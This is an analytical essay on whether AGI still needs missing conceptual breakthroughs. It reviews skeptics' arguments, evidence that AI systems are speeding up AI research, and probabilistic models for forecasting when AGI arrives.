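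In September 2025 he argued that robots would be slow to develop dexterous hands. Several companies hoped that humanoid robots would learn dexterity by watching videos of people, but videos don't record what the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand detect. The products on sale at the time provided little evidence against his view. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot that October, the company planned to have an employee remotely operate the robot for chores it had not learned.

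Driving is a more mixed case. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours. Waymo's self-driving cars had by then logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. Three months later, Waymo was taking paying passengers on freeways. The cars do learn eventually, but they need at least 10,000 times as much practice as a teenager.

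Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), drew a similar distinction in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a robot can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that getting one to pick up a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seemed "very out of reach".

The skeptics' claims about robots mostly stand on the evidence up to early 2026, but they are weaker evidence about AGI than they look. In most of this debate, AGI means a system that can do intellectual work, and a system could do nearly all of that work without being able to fold a shirt. People may also be good at seeing and moving because they inherit most of the solution from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In that case, clumsy robots would show that AI lacks this inheritance, which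 developers might replace with simulated practice, but they would be little evidence of how well AI learns.

### Sutskever and generalization

Sutskever argues that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, even though these skills are far too recent for anyone to have inherited them. He infers that people are better at learning than machines are. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

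He was trying to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but contributed so little to the economy. His example was a model asked to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug, and when the user complains about that one, it brings back the first. One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrow. Another is that researchers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want the model to do well on.

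Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career.

Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. In his view, companies loved scaling because they could be sure of getting something for their money, whereas researchers might not come up with an idea. But he doubted that a hundred times the scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He also estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

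His example of agents alternating between two bugs was soon out of date, because such agents could not have reached the time horizons METR was measuring by February 2026. In comparing models to an over-trained student, he also underestimated them, at least in mathematics, where practice on problems with checkable answers prepared them fairly well for research.

The wider pattern he described has lasted. GPT-6 Astra does far better on ARC-AGI-3 than on freelance projects, as would be expected if models generalize poorly and train on tasks that resemble the tests. Nobody who expected test scores to carry over to jobs predicted this gap, though it may close as models improve at paid work.

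Sutskever's remarks about scale are harder to evaluate, because no company has published an experiment that multiplies computing power a hundredfold and changes nothing else. Kaplan says better methods have driven most recent progress at Anthropic, as one would expect in an age of research. But Sutskever also complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas, and the large companies seem to have found many ideas since.

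If AGI does need a breakthrough, he thinks finding it may not take much computing power. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he equated to about two of today's. Apollo was different, because nobody could have tried out a Moon landing on a small budget. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas and limited computing power might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew slowly, which suggests that Patel is right.

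Sutskever says he has views about the missing principle, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them. That is understandable for someone running a company, but it means outsiders can't check his views. He thinks a solution exists because people already learn this way. Hassabis made a similar argument in 2016.

### Patel and learning on the job

Patel suggests new ideas are needed for continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills and knowledge while working. In the interview he made two separate complaints, that models need far more examples than people do and that they are much harder to teach. A researcher can mentor a junior colleague by showing them some code and talking through a problem, without designing a graded exercise for every skill.

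In a June 2025 essay, he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a student's first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next, who has to play from the notes alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but people use roughly this method to improve a language model's work for them when they rewrite its instructions. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about office work. A new employee spends the first day slowly finding out where everything is, while current models do everything "in their first hour on the job".

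Training doesn't easily make up for this on long projects. If a developer learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and it had a probability p of doing so, the result carries this much information on average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. One token of text to which a model had given a one-in-seven chance provides 2.8 bits. An agent that practices on month-long projects and rarely succeeds would therefore learn less, on average, from the result of a month's work than from reading one such token. Developers can help by running thousands of copies at once and grading the intermediate steps. But a project that depends on customers or laboratory results can't move faster than the customers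 respond or the experiments finish.

Patel later turned this into a dilemma for the companies, which were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, much of that spending would be wasted, and if they weren't, AGI was not close. But a company could reasonably spend this money to get a useful product now, even if it expects a better learner in three years.

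Evidence since then suggests that notes work better than the saxophone story implies. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn unfamiliar games entirely through notes. They test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, and the system scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics processor.

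But those games have rules that fit in a few lines. Much of what an employee learns in six months, such as whose estimates to trust, is harder to write down, like how to play the saxophone. Second Thoughts adds that work on one part of a software project slowly changes an engineer's understanding of the rest, and that those lessons are lost when an agent finishes its subtask and disappears. Better notes may help with this too, but scores on short games can't show whether they do.

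Richard Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience by changing their weights. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The usual obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network has already learned. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least useful units so that it can go on learning.

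If Sutton is right about how to solve continual learning, the problem is closer to one of execution than to a missing principle. That is surprising, because he thinks language models are the wrong starting point. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works in a model the size of Claude or Astra.

Patel at least gave dates, though neither has arrived. In June 2025 he thought there was an even chance that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts, as well as a competent manager. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

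### Chollet and unfamiliar problems

François Chollet's position has changed the most, because he built tests of it and AI systems kept beating them. He holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it has. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he pointed out in 2025 that GPT-4.5, despite its size, scored only about 10% on his first set of puzzles, where people score above 95%. He concluded that bigger pretraining runs would not produce flexible intelligence, and that progress depended on test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each problem it meets.

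He was largely right about that, as o3's result had already suggested. He wrote at the time that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This year's competition brought more support. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored 36% on the second version of the puzzles.

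But Chollet also thought more new ideas would be needed. In late 2025, the home page of the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, still carried the line "New ideas still needed". In a talk abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to measure how efficiently a player explores an unfamiliar game, and the foundation expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines.

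It did so for about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found in September that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Chollet has long thought that AI would need to combine neural networks with such explicit programs, but Astra is a neural network that produced something like them without anyone designing it to.

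One can still doubt how general the ability is. Astra's score fell to 63% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When AI systems beat the first version of the puzzles in 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributed the result to sheer optimization by AI labs. Frieder's best results likewise came from many small design choices rather than any single one. But engineers usually solve problems this way, and it is hard to see why the result should count for less because it took a lot of work.

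When the foundation announced this year's results on 4 December, it credited frontier models with being able to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and targets what the foundation calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

In 2024 Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This was a good criterion because it could be met. Ordinary people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but most have never had an original idea in mathematics or physics. If ARC-AGI-4 turns out to be hard for ordinary people too, a machine's failure on it would show that the machine is not a great inventor, but would not show that it lacks general intelligence.

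### Which objections could have been wrong

The objections differ a lot in how much they risk.

| Claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table (LeCun, 2022) | A correct answer from a model trained on text | Overtaken by 2023 |
| Errors compound, so long answers fail (LeCun) | Long answers that come out right | Overtaken |
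| Bigger pretraining runs alone won't solve ARC puzzles (Chollet) | A high score without reasoning or adaptation | Held up |
| People explore new games more efficiently than AI (ARC Prize) | An AI that needs fewer moves | Overtaken in September 2026 |
| Test scores run well ahead of useful work (Sutskever, 2025) | Similar success on tests and paid projects | Stands, though paid work is improving fast |
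| No AI will learn office jobs as people do until about 2032 (Patel, even odds) | An agent that does so much sooner | Not yet due |
| No dexterous robot hands on general sale before 2030 (Brooks, 2018) | A product | Stands |
| Improving today's architecture will never reach human level (Brooks, 2020) | Only AGI itself | Can't be tested in advance |
| Something is missing, but nobody can say what | Nothing short of agreement that AGI exists | Can't be tested |

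The last claim in the table comes from Second Thoughts, and it is more reasonable than it looks there. The essay compares AI to the computer graphics shown at an annual conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's images looked real until the next year's added proper shadows or moving hair, which showed viewers what had been missing. Even an honest observer of AI might not see what is missing until a later system has it. But this view gives no way to estimate how much is left, and it would have sounded just as convincing in 2020, 2023 and 2025.

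The number of overtaken rows is a biased guide to whether the others will be overtaken too. Objections are easiest to test when a computer can mark the answers, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on the same tasks. Those objections were therefore likely to fall first, whether or not the rest are sound. The remaining ones concern paid work for a client, months of learning in a job, and physical skill, all of which are slow and expensive to grade. ARC-AGI-4 will face a related difficulty, since its designers need a program that can recognize a new idea, and any lab with such a program could use it to train models.

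## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

AI systems now do some of the research that goes into their successors. Engineers learned from the Saturn V's flights, but the rocket could not help them design a better one. AI's role in research could make the choice between the two views matter less. If a lab can get new ideas by running more AI, its supply of ideas depends partly on its chips, electricity and money.

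In 1932, no amount of money would have gotten the American government an atomic bomb, because nobody knew what to build. If the government could have hired ten thousand tireless physicists, they might have discovered fission sooner, but it would still have had to equip their laboratories.

An optimist can therefore agree with LeCun, Sutskever and Patel about what AI lacks and still treat AGI as an execution problem with two stages. First, a lab uses known methods to build an automated AI researcher. Then that system finds whatever else AGI needs. But the first stage may fail. If a good researcher has to learn on the job and judge unfamiliar problems, and those are the abilities AI lacks, the lab would need the missing ideas before it could build the system meant to find them.

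### Two results from late 2026

The clearest public examples of AI systems finding new ideas come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found shortcuts that cut this to about 1.31ⁿ, which still grows exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no method could avoid exponential growth. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it.

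In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time is 2 to a power that becomes an ever smaller fraction of the number of variables, n, as n grows. People had posed the question, but according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own version ten days later with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result is closer to AI research than most proofs are, because a better way to train a model is also an algorithm.

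Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture involved more human guidance. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents proved one case, with the mathematician Carlo Pagano guiding them. The conjecture is about class groups. In some extended number systems, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures how far the system is from unique factorization. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra noticed patterns in tables of class groups. To explain them, they proposed that, roughly, groups with more symmetries should appear less often.

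In both examples, people had stated the question decades earlier. Cohen and Lenstra's principle, more than the proof, looks like the kind of idea skeptics think AI can't produce.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much AI research AI already does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

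By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Claude isn't an ideal judge of its own contribution. The index also doesn't separate having an idea from carrying it out. A lab could hand all its debugging and data cleaning to AI, which might easily be a quarter of the work, while people still chose every research direction.

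Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing judgment. Researchers gave Claude models records of real research sessions that stopped shortly before the human researcher took a wrong turn. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 picked a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview later did so 64% of the time. It is easier to improve on a researcher's choice when the researcher is about to make a mistake, so the improvement between the two models is more informative than either score.

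The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes everyday research as largely a chain of such decisions. That may be right, but a researcher can make a long series of sensible decisions about a problem that wasn't worth working on. BeInCrypto also reports that Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to judge which problems matter most.

### METR's assessment of the acceleration

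This help matters little unless Anthropic's models are improving faster, and METR concludes that they are. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

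| Way of estimating the speed-up since October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

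The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic may also have underestimated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

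METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. A missing idea could be a bottleneck that nobody notices in advance, because progress can continue for decades before it stalls, as it did with airplane altitude records.

#### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra works out how much faster Anthropic's staff must be improving methods if overall progress has doubled. Suppose that on a logarithmic scale, better methods add s to a model's capability each year and extra training compute adds c. If the total doubles while c stays the same, methods have to add 2(s + c) − c, or 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

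Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times the labor. A faster lab also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

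Other estimates vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress. The post disputes an Anthropic estimate, which implied that the speed-up would have to be closer to 40-fold.

Cotra pictures a tenfold speed-up as a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. An idea that would otherwise have taken them ten years of thought might take one, if they could test it quickly enough. But if the whole field is looking in the wrong place, as Brooks believes, the speed-up would only give them more time to look there.

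### Proving a conjecture and framing a concept

The best-developed argument that AI can't supply the missing ideas comes from Google DeepMind. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, builds on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of white beans:

| Inference | What one knows | What one infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
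| Induction | These beans came from this bag and are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and so are these | These beans came from this bag |

Abduction also includes inventing a new rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produced general relativity.

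The argument depends on how little data Einstein had. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann to discard nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed them by two years. But Zahavy argues that the model would not have come up with the assumptions itself.

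The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict this, because the hypothesis was fully defined before any AI system started work on it. But general relativity is an unusually unfavorable comparison for AI research, because physicists in 1907 had almost no failures of Newton's theory to explain, while AI researchers can point to many freelance projects that their best models fail.

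Zahavy traces Einstein's leap to imagined physical experience and proposes giving models realistic simulated worlds. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no such experience in 1900, when he proposed that energy comes in units of hν, a constant times the frequency. Planck first guessed a formula that fitted new measurements of heat radiation, then arrived at the units about two months later while trying to justify it. His example is encouraging for AI research, which also has many formulas fitted to data.

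Balani and Panda suspect that models lack something else, a mechanism that makes the consequences of being wrong serious enough to force a model to change its conclusions. They argue that a transformer with fixed weights can't have one. But labs retrain their models and abandon approaches that fail, so this objection is stronger against a single model than against a lab that uses many.

There is little experimental evidence. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can give up their usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and finds that several can. But people supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to find his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, since laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. "Structurally incapable" therefore seems too strong,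 although a confirmed hypothesis may still fall far short of a new theory.

A machine can also test a new idea about AI more easily than a new idea about gravity. An agent can test a training method without a body or a falling elevator, because the experiment runs on a computer.

### More agents and more experiments

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running a great many agents would help much if each had only a slight chance of finding the missing idea. He argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains may stop altogether. He cites OpenAI, where each researcher's token use grew 124-fold but the number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held steady, ten times the tokens would yield about 25% more experiments.

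Those experiments may have been larger or better chosen, so the figures don't prove that the extra tokens were wasted. Naam also wrote about two weeks before METR published its assessment, and he expected to revise his conclusions as new data came in. He left open whether teams of agents can make conceptual breakthroughs.

Whether running many agents would turn up a missing idea depends largely on whether they fail independently. If each agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will find it. But copies of one model have had the same training and may share the same blind spots. If the model can't think of the idea, running more copies won't help.

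The economist Noah Smith republished Naam's essay on his blog. His introduction notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. VentureBeat reported that the swarm had 10,000 agents and that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data. Swarms can apparently solve very hard problems, but it isn't certain that all the ideas in this solution came from the machines.

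Mathematics also suits swarms because checking a proof takes little effort. Testing a new training method can take much more. If agents propose a thousand methods and a lab can test each with 0.1% of the computing power of a frontier training run, testing them all uses as much as one such run. If a method has to reach a tenth of full scale before its advantage appears, the tests use as much as a hundred frontier runs. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, so the most valuable ideas may be the ones that take a lot of computing power to recognize. More AI can then produce more candidates than anyone has the computing power to test.

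### How DeepMind treats paradigm shifts

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and others, examines how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence, which it defines as outperforming tens of thousands of human experts working together for ten years. It describes four routes: scaling, teams of agents, AI that improves AI, and a paradigm shift, meaning a sharp departure from training large transformers to predict data. Legg and his colleagues expect progress on several routes at once, and suggest that researchers may pursue paradigm shifts harder if scaling reaches a ceiling.

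*谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*, AI寒武纪's Chinese summary of a Google DeepMind report, gives examples of possible shifts, such as chips that imitate the brain's electrical spikes or pretraining based on reinforcement learning. The report describes such shifts as hard to predict and expresses doubt that enlarging current kinds of models would be enough even for AGI.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a later DeepMind essay, also treats paradigm shifts and self-improvement as separate pathways. This separation is useful for listing possibilities, but an AI system that found a new paradigm through its own research would be following both.

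Two of the bottlenecks in the DeepMind report would affect such a researcher directly. First, research gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas, although automation might compensate. Second, today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be able to recombine them but not form new ones from raw data. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. In the report's example, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, however much data it had.

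That is a harsh example, because people needed 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and thousands contributed. A fairer test would let many copies of the model work for a long time and learn from each other's results. The report adds that new concepts have to survive experiments in the physical world, which could keep AI from advancing faster than those experiments can be run. This limit would matter a lot in biology, but less for training methods.

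### What would show that an AI had made the breakthrough

Claude could lead 60% of Anthropic's research next year, and METR could find progress running at four times the old rate, without any AI having made a conceptual breakthrough, because both could come from doing familiar work faster.

A convincing case that an AI system had found a missing idea would start with a new training method whose results the old method could not match, even with more money. A lab could check this by training models of several sizes with each method. If the old method needed a thousand times the computing power to do as well, or if models trained with it never learned on the job at any size, the new method would be an advance comparable to the transformer.

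The lab would then have to show where the idea came from by publishing the agents' instructions and working notes. For the idea to count as the agents' own, the instructions could ask for a way for models to keep learning after training, but could not suggest a method such as Sutton's continual backpropagation. A second lab should also be able to reproduce the gain.

Researchers could first try this test on a known idea. They could train a model only on text from before June 2017, when the transformer paper came out, give its agents the computing power of that time, and see whether they came up with something as good as the transformer. The result would be easier to judge than that of Hassabis's Einstein test, because a computer could measure how well the new network performed. But the model would have less text to learn from, and the researchers would have to avoid giving it hints.

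Outsiders might not hear about a breakthrough for some time. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it could help other developers, and a new training method would help them much more.

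## How the comparison changes forecasts of when AGI arrives

If a lab can find a missing idea and keep it secret, outsiders have to forecast when AGI will arrive without knowing whether any ideas are still missing. They can still work out how much their forecast depends on this. The calculations below about Apollo's schedule, missing ideas and mixed views use made-up inputs for illustration. Published forecasts come after them.

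### Apollo's schedule applied to AI

If building AGI is like going to the Moon, a forecaster can add Apollo's eight years to the date when the AI effort began. That date is arbitrary, because AI had no equivalent of Kennedy's speech to mark its start. Starting from 2020 gives 2028, and starting from 2025 gives 2033.

| Possible start | What happened | Plus 3½ years (Manhattan Project) | Plus 8 years (Apollo) |
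|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hassabis calls DeepMind an Apollo program | 2019 | 2023 |
| 2020 | Kaplan's scaling laws and GPT-3 appear | 2023 | 2028 |
| 2025 | Technology companies invest over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure | 2028 | 2033 |

Three of the six dates have passed, and few people think AGI arrived on any of them. When Kennedy gave his speech, NASA had a goal, a way to calculate what the goal required, and a president willing to ask for the money. In AI, these came years apart. DeepMind had the goal in 2015 but only a small staff, and by 2020 developers had a formula but were still spending little. Sarma and colleagues put 2025 spending well above Apollo's share of the economy, but the companies still have no agreed calculation of what AGI requires.

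Apollo's eight-year timeline also depended on its budget. On the budget that Low's group at NASA had in mind, the program might have taken fifteen years. So even someone who is sure that AGI is an execution problem can't use Apollo to forecast when AGI will arrive without also guessing how quickly spending produces progress.

### Waiting for missing ideas

Now suppose that AGI needs k more ideas, and that researchers find them at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that they have all k within t years is:

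P = 1 − e^(−λt) Σ(λt)^i/i!, with i from 0 to k−1

The part after the minus sign is the chance of having found fewer than k ideas. If researchers find one idea every eight years on average, λ is 1/8, and over five years λt is 0.625. The chance of finding nothing is e^(−0.625), or about 54%, so the chance of finding at least one is 46%. The chance of finding exactly one is 0.625 times 54%, or about 33%. If AGI needs two ideas, finding only one isn't enough, and the chance of success falls to 13%.

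After researchers find the last idea, someone has to turn it into a working system. The transformer paper came out three years before GPT-3, and OpenAI's first encouraging results with reasoning models came a little over a year before it released o1. If building takes two years, researchers have only three of the five years to find the ideas.

| Ideas missing | One idea per eight years | Three times that rate | One idea per eight years, then two years to build | Three times that rate, then two years to build |
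|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 85% | 31% | 68% |
| 2 | 13% | 56% | 5% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 29% | 1% | 10% |

The figures for the chance of having AGI within five years range from 1% to 85%, even though they all assume that AGI needs a breakthrough. AI systems that do research might triple the rate of breakthroughs, which would more than offset needing a second breakthrough.

The rate of one idea per eight years is not absurd, since about six years separated the transformer from the first good results with reasoning models. But people can name those two advances because they worked, and the timing of past successes is weak evidence of how long the field will wait for an idea it still lacks.

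The formula also applies only if researchers look for the ideas one at a time. If separate teams could look for two ideas at once, each at the slower rate, each team would have a 46% chance of success within five years, and the chance of having both ideas by then would be about 22% instead of 13%. They could do this only if someone knew what the second idea was for before the first was found.

### Mixing the two views

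A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can average their forecasts. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 80% under the execution view and 13% under the other view with two ideas missing. With equal weights, the combined forecast is (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 13%), or 46.5%.

The 46.5% probability of AGI within five years is fine for placing a bet but a poor guide to planning. People may take it to mean that AGI is approaching moderately fast, which neither view predicts. A government would do better to ask what it would regret if each view proved correct.

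Evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds favoring one view by how many times as likely the evidence is under that view as under the other. If the odds start even and the evidence is four times as likely under the execution view, the odds become four to one in its favor. The weight on execution rises from 50% to 80%, which raises the forecast to about 67%.

It is hard to find evidence that separates the two views, because both sides can claim the same result afterward, as they do with the transformer and reasoning models. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down how likely a result is under each view before it arrives. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best agent now completes 41% of freelance projects. Suppose the forecaster gives agents a 60% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2027 if AGI is an execution problem, and a 15% chance if two ideas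 are missing. Success would then raise the weight on the execution view from 50% to 80%. Failure would lower it to 32% and lower the five-year forecast to about 34%.

Time passing without AGI is also evidence against the execution view. The chance of five years passing without AGI is 20% under the execution view and 87% under the other view. If that happens, a forecaster who began with equal weight on the two views should then put only about 19% on execution.

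### Davidson's prior

The waiting-time formula gives the same chance of AGI arriving in the next five years however many years have passed without it, even though a long wait is reason to suspect that the true rate is lower than assumed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, addresses this by treating the rate as unknown and lowering the estimate as years pass without success.

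Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person hears how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what this person should have expected in 2021.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise every day so far. His rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Given 64 years of failure to build AGI by 2020, it puts the chance of success at 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. But it also gives researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is far too high.

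Davidson replaces that 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", the chance that one year of work would have been enough at the start. With his preferred settings, if the first-trial probability is 1/γ and n years have failed, the chance of success within the next m years is:

m/(γ + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2. If γ is 300, the chance from 2021 to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

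Almost everything depends on γ, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
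| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson's most informative class contains 11 advances that took a median of 75 years to complete, nearly ten times as long as Apollo. The class of projects under way in 2020 serves as a check, because a method that predicted large numbers of world-changing inventions every decade would be flawed. The figure for mathematical conjectures has the best data, but it predates AI systems that can prove or disprove them.

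Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak. He also repeats the calculation, replacing the one-year trial with a 1% increase in either the total work that AI researchers have ever done or the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so each year contains more trials, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researchers' work and to 15% with computing power. After combining the three approaches and allowing for some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

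In Davidson's model, a long record of failure lowers the chance of AGI only slightly if that chance was small to begin with. If it started at 1 in 300 a year, 64 years without success lower it to 1 in 364. This counts against the occasional argument that success can't be near because AI researchers have failed for so long. In the model, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% had to have believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

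A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and so can't have a sensible probability. Describing research as a series of lottery tickets is odd, since the work of 1957 could not have produced AGI by luck. Davidson replies that the lottery need not be literally true, because the method only needs a reasonable spread of probability over how long the work might take. That seems a fair defense of the formula, but people will still choose very different values for γ.

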